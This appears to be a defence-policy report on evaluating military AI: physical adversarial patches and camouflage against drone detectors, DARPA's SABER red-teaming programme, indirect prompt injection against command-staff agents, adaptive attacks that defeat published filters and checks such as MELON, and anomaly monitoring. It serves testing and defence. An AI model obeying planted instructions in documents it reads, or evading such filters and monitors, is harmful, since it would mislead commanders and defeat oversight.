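An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel that reaches the model. An enemy who fixes a patterned panel to a truck roof has less control, because the weather, the distance and the drone's camera all alter the pattern before the model processes it. Some attacks that work well on a computer therefore fail outdoors. But an enemy in the field can also, for example, jam a sensor or break into the network that stores the model, and most laboratory tests leave out such attacks.

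### What changes when the target is a real object

Robust accuracy lets the attacker choose the most damaging change separately for each image. A truck carries the same panel in every frame. Suppose the enemy has three patterns, and each hides the truck from one of three directions only. An attacker who edits images can use the right pattern every time and hide the truck in all three views. The enemy in the field has to pick one pattern, and A's drone will still find the truck from the other two directions. The lowest detection rate the enemy can achieve is

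min over p of (1/m) · Σⱼ d(p, cⱼ)

where p is the pattern, c₁ to cₘ are the viewing conditions, and d is 1 if the model detects the vehicle and 0 if it does not. In the example this is two thirds, whereas choosing the worst pattern for each view separately gives zero. The separate choice can never give a higher rate than the single one, so image-by-image attacks tend to exaggerate what a given set of patterns can do. On the other hand, a real panel does not have to stay within a small ε.

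An adversarial pattern loses its effect quickly with distance. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, pointed straight down from 50 metres, records about 3 cm of ground per pixel, so a panel one metre wide spans 33 pixels. From 500 metres, the panel spans about three pixels and blurs into a few patches of colour, while a six-metre truck still spans 20 pixels and the model may recognise it. A low-flying drone's camera captures the roof at a slant or not at all. Glare and shadow also shift the pattern's colours, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show.

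Cameras also process the picture before the model receives it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues showing that differences in this processing between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works. So if a patch fails against one ally's drone, another ally cannot assume it would fail against its own, even if both drones run the same model.

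Tracking software combines detections from many frames, which also makes the attacker's job harder. If a panel hides a truck in 90 of 100 frames, the ten remaining detections may be enough to track it. Attacks on tracking have begun to appear. Woo and Lee mention printable patches by Long and colleagues that disrupt both object detection and the record of which object is which.

Many military systems have several sensors. A printed panel changes the visible image, but a warm engine may still show up in the thermal one. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, a 2026 paper on attacking detectors that combine visible and infrared images, cites earlier work on a single patch meant to fool both. An enemy with a jammer or a laser might not need such a patch, because it could disable the thermal sensor and leave the drone dependent on the camera that the panel can fool. An enemy with a cyber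 unit could steal the model from A's network and design the panel to fool that model.

### How testers measure robustness to patches and camouflage

Testers usually begin on a computer by inserting a pattern into recorded images, simulating changes in angle, size and brightness, and measuring how far the model's detections fall. They then print the pattern, put it on or near a real vehicle, film the vehicle under several conditions, and compare the results with those from footage of the same vehicle without the pattern. A careful test also includes a plain panel of the same size, because covering part of the vehicle with anything may lower the model's score.

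Woo and Lee tested adversarial patches in the field against YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they adapted to find cars in aerial images. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. They compared patches on the car's roof, around the car, and on its two sides only, and measured the objectness score, the model's confidence that an object is present.

In digital tests, the patches around the car worked best, reducing the score by an average of 85.51%. In the field, the roof patch worked best because it was consistently visible. Its "objectness score ratio" was between 0.197 and 0.343. If this ratio is the score with the patch divided by the score without it, as the name suggests, the car kept roughly 20% to 34% of its original score.

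A test centre that ran only the computer stage would have prepared for the wrong patch placement. Woo and Lee also found that simulating weather while designing the patches did not necessarily make them more effective and could make them less so. More elaborate simulation therefore does not replace outdoor testing.

The figures do not show how many cars the model missed, which is what B would want to know. A car that scored 0.95 without the patch would score between 0.19 and 0.33 with it. A would not report that car if its threshold were 0.6, but would still report it at a threshold of 0.15. The experiment tested only one detector, and only on civilian cars, so it provides little evidence about other models or military vehicles.

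Ordinary camouflage is a deliberate manipulation, even though nobody designs it against a particular model, so it needs its own test. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set for recognising 15 classes of military vehicle. The researchers had 360 training images, or 24 per class, and 432 test images without camouflage. They also collected 303 images from the web of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

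Camouflaged images were available for only seven classes, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks, so the researchers compare results on these images with results on 190 images of the same classes without camouflage. Most of the camouflaged vehicles are still clearly visible because the photographers stood close by on the ground. The set therefore tests whether a model can tell similar vehicles apart, while A's drone must first find them from above.

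Only 69 images show multispectral camouflage, which limits what such a set can establish. If a model classified 70% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, even if web photographs were a random sample of what a drone would see. The camouflaged and uncamouflaged images are also different photographs, so a fall in accuracy might partly reflect the season or the camera. A field test can avoid this by filming the same vehicle with and without its net.

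### From GARD to SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes on deceiving AI, the earlier of which was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, DARPA was concerned that attacks developed by academics required "progressively less knowledge" of the target system while remaining strong against countermeasures. GARD was meant to develop theoretical foundations for defending AI against deception.

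The later programme, SABER, works from the attacker's side and is meant to build a model red team that can attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, states the premise that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to fielded systems therefore remain largely unknown.

DARPA's call for proposals *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explains why the agency does not trust laboratory results to show how well attacks would work in the field. Researchers often assume that they have the model's weights (its learned parameters) and can feed it inputs directly. They also tend to attack single images, while a sensor in the field produces a stream of data as it and its target move. DARPA concludes that earlier work gives a large upper bound on the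 effect of attacks, and that nobody knows whether attacks would reach that bound in practice.

The war in Ukraine qualifies this premise. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russian forces have painted trucks with vivid stripes, which experts interpret as an attempt to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes a truck look unlike the images used to train the model. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the model and the Russians could then change the paint. RFE/RL does not say how many trucks the stripes saved, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, declined to discuss specifics. Armies are evidently trying to deceive AI in combat, but DARPA is still right that no one has published a measured effect.

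### The systems and the red team's access

In the first of SABER's two exercises, the red team tries to slow a ground vehicle that drives itself across country to a goal. The vehicle will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder identifies the vehicle as one from RACER, DARPA's off-road autonomy programme, and DARPA does not correct this in its answer. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a RACER exercise in Kentucky in which four vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies by themselves while a human approved each engagement. A request from European allies prompted that exercise, so the results of an attack on these vehicles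 would interest them.

In the second exercise, the red team tries to make rotary-wing drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones will probably use only optical and thermal sensors. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the vehicle and the drone differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement for methods developed on them to apply to new systems. His argument is reasonable, but two systems are a small sample.

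The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and other manipulation of signals and sensors. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could intervene, including the terrain that the sensors record, the stored training data and the feed that carries the model's output. The attack must work through the AI, so the team may steal the weights over a network to design a better patch, or tamper with them so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

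DARPA's call for proposals rules out giving the team passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors beforehand, so the team has to gain access as well as carry out the attack. According to the FAQ, the experiments will cover white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. With hidden-box access, the attackers presumably cannot even submit inputs and observe the outputs. Comparing results across these levels of access could be the most useful part of SABER for an ally. If an attack halved the vehicle's speed when the team had the weights but reduced it by only a tenth when it did not, A would know how much protection it gains by keeping the weights secret.

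### Schedule, scoring and results so far

SABER lasts 24 months. It begins with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month ground exercise, a nine-month drone exercise and two months for documenting the methods. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. DARPA then expects the team's score to rise 10%, 20% and finally 40% above that baseline.

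The score, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), is

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three θ are weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and T and C are both 0.5. The denominator is 0.6 and the score about 1.67. If the red team then cuts T and C to 0.2, the score rises to 2.5, or 50% more, although the vehicle is no slower than before.

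This makes sense for DARPA, because an attack that an enemy can mount cheaply and quickly is a greater threat. But ARTE rates the attackers, and B would need P itself to judge the vehicle. The rise over nine months will also be hard to interpret. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than one without them, yet the published schedule includes no second team that keeps the old tools. By the ninth month the red team will have attacked the same system three times, so some of its improvement may come from practice.

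DARPA originally planned to start in early November 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026 and that DARPA announced a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said it would lead the work on physical attacks. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027.

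DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026. Allies may not see many later either, because lead contractors must be American, exercise participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA reviews every publication. By contrast, the AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) attacked robotic vehicles together in their TORVICE trial.

### Do laboratory attacks overstate or understate the danger?

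Those who think the danger is overstated emphasise how much an attacker would need to know. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are infeasible in operations, because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the system or would have to deliver the attack by an impractical route. RAND's summary adds that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective, and that combining sensors, sampling rates and image resolutions can reduce the risk further. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly warns that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world.

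The Russian stripes fit this view, since anyone with paint can apply them and nothing suggests that anybody optimised them against a Ukrainian model. Russia has also laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said this made it difficult for many vision models to identify the planes. If such simple methods work, it hardly helps A that sophisticated ones are impractical. RAND's argument supports testing nets, paint and tyres first, but it does little to justify trusting the model. RAND also studied only attacks that hide things, and an enemy might prefer to make a civilian lorry look like a rocket launcher.

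Bastian, by contrast, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that the weaknesses of AI are known, but that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that assessment has been "overly focused on the model", although an enemy could also attack the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. On this view, a team that tries only printed patches and finds that they fail has learned little about an enemy who also has jammers and hackers. The survey of operational threats partly supports this view. It describes cyber attacks on the AI part of a system as often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker has cyber access.

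Bastian has a programme to justify, and no public measurement yet shows how much combining methods adds. But the two concerns are compatible. Suppose a roof panel hides a truck 50% of the time if the enemy has the detection model and 10% of the time if it does not, and the enemy has a 30% chance of stealing the model. Overall, the panel would hide the truck 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% of the time. A white-box test would overestimate this rate at 50%, and a field test without any intrusion would underestimate it at 10%.

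The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is largely about how likely the enemy is to obtain the model. That depends on A's network security and on where the model runs. A flies its drones over a contested border, so if they carry the model on board, the enemy may be able to recover it from a wreck. RAND's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a model that stays in a guarded data centre than for one that regularly flies within reach of enemy air defences.

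Combined attacks also weaken RAND's argument about sensors. A second sensor protects the drone only if it still works and the enemy cannot deceive it in the same way as the first. Tests of the drone should disable each sensor in turn and then attack the ones that remain.

### What a field test must record

B can check whether a result applies to its own situation and repeat the test under similar conditions, even though it cannot recreate the weather on A's test range. To make this possible, A's report must describe much more than the patch. The table combines the conditions DARPA lists for SABER with other sources of variation in the experiments above.

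| What A should record | Why B needs it |
|---|---|
| What the red team knew about the system, how it gained access, and how much time, money and computing power it used | B's enemy may know more or have a larger budget |
| The vehicle, the exact pattern or camouflage, its position and its condition | A creased or muddy panel may work differently |
| Distance, height and viewing angle, and the movement of the drone and the vehicle | A patch that works at 50 metres may fail at 500 |
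| Time of day, position of the sun, cloud, haze, temperature and terrain | Light affects the visible image, and temperature the thermal one |
| Each sensor's type, resolution, settings and processing software, and whether it was working | The same patch can behave differently on another camera |
| Model version, detection threshold, tracking software, defences, and what the human operator could see and do | A missed detection in one frame may not cause a missed track |
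| Every run, including failed attacks and runs without any attack | B cannot calculate a success rate from selected successes |

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) supports several of these entries. It recommends varying the light and sensor position in test data, and it warns that a model can look more accurate than it is if its test data were gathered in the same way as its training data. It also concludes that no single defence stops every attack. It lists gradient masking as a defence, but adaptive attackers have repeatedly got around it, so B would learn very little from a report that says only that A's model "was defended".

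Because field tests are expensive, testers may fly too few missions to tell whether even a large drop in performance is due to chance. Suppose a drone completes nine of ten missions without an attack and six of ten under attack. If the same 15 successes fell at random among the 20 flights, the attacked group would do at least this badly about 15% of the time. Testers should also alternate flights with and without the attack, so that changes in daylight affect both groups about equally.

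A should also keep the raw sensor recordings so that B can run its own model on the same footage and count how many vehicles it misses. B would still need its own red team and truck to test its model against a patch designed specifically to fool it.

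## Robustness of language models and agents used in command work

According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day strike campaign. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal in August, Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

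Suppose country B's artillery staff use an agent built on such a model. Each morning it summarizes the day's messages, A's vehicle tracks and a batch of captured documents. It can also request drone flights and reorder the target list. An enemy who knows that B collects abandoned papers could leave behind one written to manipulate the agent.

### Why text needs a different definition

Robust accuracy for images depends on a limit, ε, on how far the attacker may change each pixel value, such as 8/255, but words can't be changed by a numerical amount. Counting the changed words does not solve this, because adding "not" to an order reverses it, while a whole paragraph can be rewritten without changing its meaning. A report written entirely by the enemy also has no original to compare it with.

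Testers limit where the attacker may write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which each scenario gave attackers one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. Attackers could write anything there. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens, and small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks in text than in images.

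Failure also means something different for agents. A's vehicle recogniser fails when it gives a wrong label, but an agent can do damage while writing a plausible summary. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In B's headquarters, the missing message could be a warning that friendly troops have moved into the target area.

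For each scenario, testers have to specify the forbidden action and check whether the agent took it. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked the agent's tool use, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included hiding the attack from the user. An attack succeeded only if it passed both checks. Testers should also record how often the agent completes its work when not under attack, because an agent that refuses every request would otherwise get a perfect score for robustness.

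B can rule out some harmful actions without testing any text. If the agent that processes captured papers has no tool for reordering the target list, nothing in those papers can make it do so. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs, which restrict an agent's capabilities and keep untrusted text away from decisions about what it does next. However, text in the papers can still distort the agent's summary, and B's staff may reorder the list themselves after reading it.

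### Success rates and the number of attempts

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a planted text may work once and fail the next time. An attacker can also try again with a different text. Testers report two different quantities:

success rate per attempt = successful attempts / all attempts

success rate at k = share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds

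If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

success rate at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% with 10 attempts and reaches 50% at 69.

Attempts are rarely independent, partly because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose attacks on B's agent succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts now succeeds in only 43% of the scenarios. If attacks instead always succeed in 1% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why the fifth attempt failed can write a better sixth one, and one who finds a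 wording that works can reuse it elsewhere. The formula's result can therefore be too high or too low.

Published results for Anthropic's Claude models are all below the formula's prediction, which the last column calculates from the success rate for one attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test.

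| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, same test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

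For Opus 4.5, the gap is small after 10 attempts and large after 100, probably because almost every attack failed in some scenarios. B could not have calculated the 63% from the 4.7%, so A's report should give the success rate at several values of k.

The relevant k depends on how many attempts the enemy can make. An enemy who leaves papers in abandoned trucks might get a hundred attempts in a week, but would not see how the agent responded to any of them. The enemy could still test its attacks beforehand, because anyone can buy access to the public versions of many of these models.

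### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Developers have tried to protect language models with extra instructions, special training, filters and hidden checks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

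In all their automated attacks, the attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. One version adapts the gradient methods used on images. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it when its texts work. A third is a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the most successful candidates. The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 human participants.

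Two of the defences rely on instructions: Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the genetic algorithm succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

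MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the planted text probably caused it. The genetic algorithm evaded MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

As with image defences, if A reports only that a standard set of planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time, B learns little about how well the system would resist a determined enemy.

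The researchers gave themselves advantages that an enemy might lack. They assumed plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider normally could not. They also tested each defence differently, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and B would be unwise to remove its own just because an expert can get past them.

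### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. They caused more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The higher success rate of indirect injection is a problem for a headquarters, which can vet its staff but not whoever wrote the captured documents its agents read.

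The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark. A single attack from it caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the rate was close to 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked against at least one model, the result shows how quickly an enemy with a stock of proven attacks would succeed, but is less informative about an enemy who starts from nothing.

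Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition, limited to indirect attacks, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and on Gemini in all 37. If B used Opus 4.5, it would learn more about where the agent is vulnerable from those 13 scenarios than from the 0.5% success rate.

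The attack success rate here depends heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They had 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, and a report could correctly give either figure as the success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation before the planted text and knew exactly which action to cause. An enemy would seldom know that much. However, the rates average over all attempts, including beginners', and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. A skilled enemy with the same information could do better than the average, so B should not treat 0.5% as a ceiling.

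The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An enemy therefore has good reason to rehearse attacks on the most robust model it can buy, since whatever works there will probably work on weaker models too. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so buying from different companies may protect allies less than they expect.

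Buying a more capable model does not reliably protect against attacks. Models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks against them (r = −0.31), and this correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

The tool-using agents in this competition worked in areas such as online shopping, healthcare, finance and software development, so the results cannot show how B's own agent would handle a forged intelligence report. But the organisers keep the test up to date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they have repeated the competition several times in 2026, and a separate three-week contest offers large prizes for attacks on agents in commercial software.

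### Results for newer models

The newer models are much more robust. As the table above shows, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On the same test, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. It also notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

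Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what B's agent would face, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The figures also come from the product's own developer.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, its report on the model's tests, includes an evaluation without safeguards. With extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. But on the test with 15 attempts, Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four, at 5.9%. If one ally had run only the first test and another only the second, they would have disagreed about which model to buy.

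Attack success rates also depend on the model's settings. Without extended thinking, the rate fell from 31.5% to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 but rose slightly for Opus 5, from 3.70% to 4.30%. The environment in which an agent works can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, although the same model had a rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts on the graphical interface, or 57.1% with safeguards. B needs results for the tools, settings and safeguards that its own agent will use.

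### Automated and human red teams

Attacks on images depend largely on computation, and simple algorithms easily beat human attackers, but people are still better at attacks using text. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' genetic algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it sets the combined results of a group against those of a single method. One tester at A's centre might well do worse than the algorithm.

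Automated testing is better than human testing at repetition. A test centre can run thousands of stored attacks against every new version of a model, on a secret network, without recruiting anybody. Rerunning the 2,679 attacks on 15 models took about 39,000 runs. Finding new attacks automatically can take much more computation. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens.

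The competitions look cheap by comparison, with prize money of $171,800 in the first and $40,000 in the second, or roughly $3 and $5 per successful attack. These figures exclude the organisers' costs and the time of the many participants who won little or nothing. A defence ministry could not copy this arrangement for a classified system, because it would have to find attackers with security clearances and pay them for their time.

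An automated attacker optimises only for what its scoring rule rewards. If the rule counts unauthorised changes to B's target list, the attacker is not steered towards text that makes the agent reveal a battery's position in a web search. Scoring can also go wrong when it relies on another language model, because an attack may fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successes by hand.

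Human attackers may notice the leaked position, but their testing is uneven. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants chose their own targets and often reused attacks that had worked before. The group of attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios came from one person. Without that person, the competition might have missed these attacks, and the models would have looked safer.

Hacking contests against conventional software suggest that the two approaches work well together. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that on the hardest of three challenges, a team of humans and AI got much further than any team of AI agents alone. The agents had identified the problem in outline but often failed to act on the details, and some lacked the administrator rights that their tools needed. For B's agent, people could sensibly look for new kinds of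 attack while software generates variations and repeats them on every update.

War on the Rocks reports that a US strategy from January requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models (the most advanced ones) within 30 days of release, and that in May the department raised the number of companies authorised to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The 2025 competition alone took about 30 days, so testers working to this deadline will be tempted to run only the automated part.

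### The Defense Innovation Unit's request for a test harness

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for software that would do much of this testing. Their request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, seeks a test harness, which is software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and scores its answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the harness must connect to any company's model, produce reports, and automatically evaluate new models as they arrive. It must also work on classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

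DIU's request includes automated red teaming, with "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". If this means replaying a fixed list, the harness would have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed, and a developer could train its model to resist everything on the list. However, DIU also asks for benchmarks that resist gaming. Press accounts mention human experts who judge workload and performance, but no human attackers.

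The harness must also simulate slow, intermittent and jammed connections, because these affect the agent's resistance to attack as well as its reliability. If B's filter for planted instructions runs on a distant server and the enemy jams the link, the agent either stops working or continues without the filter. Testers could run the same attacks with the link working, slowed and cut, and record what the agent does each time.

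Another requirement is to compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes DIU as wanting to know whether such teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". For B, testers would give all three groups the same documents, some of them forged, and count the harmful decisions. If planted text caused a harmful action in 4% of cases and B's staff caught half of them, the team's rate would be 2%. But staff who see only a summary that conceals the attack might catch almost none, and those who check every source may save no time by using the agent. Officers working without AI might also believe some of the forgeries, so testers need to compare the agent's failures with theirs.

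DIU also wants benchmarks for particular missions at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that suppliers must define the scoring clearly and use open models to set baselines. The baselines could be useful to allies. If state A published an open model's score on its secret benchmark, state B would at least know whether A's agent did better or worse than a model B can test itself. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for similar measures across the US defence department, including red teaming before deployment and benchmarking throughout a model's life.

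Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the request appeared. DIU does not appear to have announced an award by early October 2026.

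## Automated anomaly detection in service

The second part of the proposal is automated anomaly detection, which raises alerts while a model is in use. The term covers at least four jobs: detecting inputs unlike the training data, gradual change, deliberate manipulation, and odd behaviour by the system itself. A monitor that does one job well may be useless for another, so B cannot interpret an alert from A without knowing which kind of monitor produced it.

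### Unfamiliar inputs and gradual change

A vehicle recogniser gives one of its known labels to every vehicle it detects, even a type that was missing from its training images. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which proposes a detector for images, distinguishes near cases, whose content differs slightly from the training data, from far cases, whose setting also differs. It also treats degraded versions of familiar images as out-of-distribution. The near cases probably matter most, because mislabelling a new rocket launcher on an old lorry chassis is more dangerous than mislabelling a fishing boat.

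The simplest detectors use the model's own output. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The confidence method flags an image if the highest probability is low. But the conversion keeps only the differences between the logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 6, −2 and −3, although the second image matched every label less well. The energy score keeps this information:

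E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zⱼ is the logit for label j. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −6 for the second, and a higher energy is more suspicious. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real pair of images, one familiar and one not, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it computes the logits. The detector flags an image whose features lie far from those of all the training images. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common measures. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image is from the centre of a class, adjusted for how widely that class normally spreads. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the k-th closest training image.

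*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that these methods test for unusual features or low confidence rather than whether an image comes from a new source. If A's network learned only to tell lorries from tanks, its features may ignore launch tubes, and the new launcher's features will then resemble a lorry's. The best measure of distance also depends on what the unfamiliar images look like, which A's engineers do not know in advance. The paper concludes that some of the resulting errors are irreducible.

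Drift monitors check many inputs together. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex of example frameworks for the European Defence Agency, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from model drift, a change in the model's performance. Measuring performance requires the true labels, which often arrive late or never, so the working group recommends logging the model's outputs and the statistical properties of its inputs.

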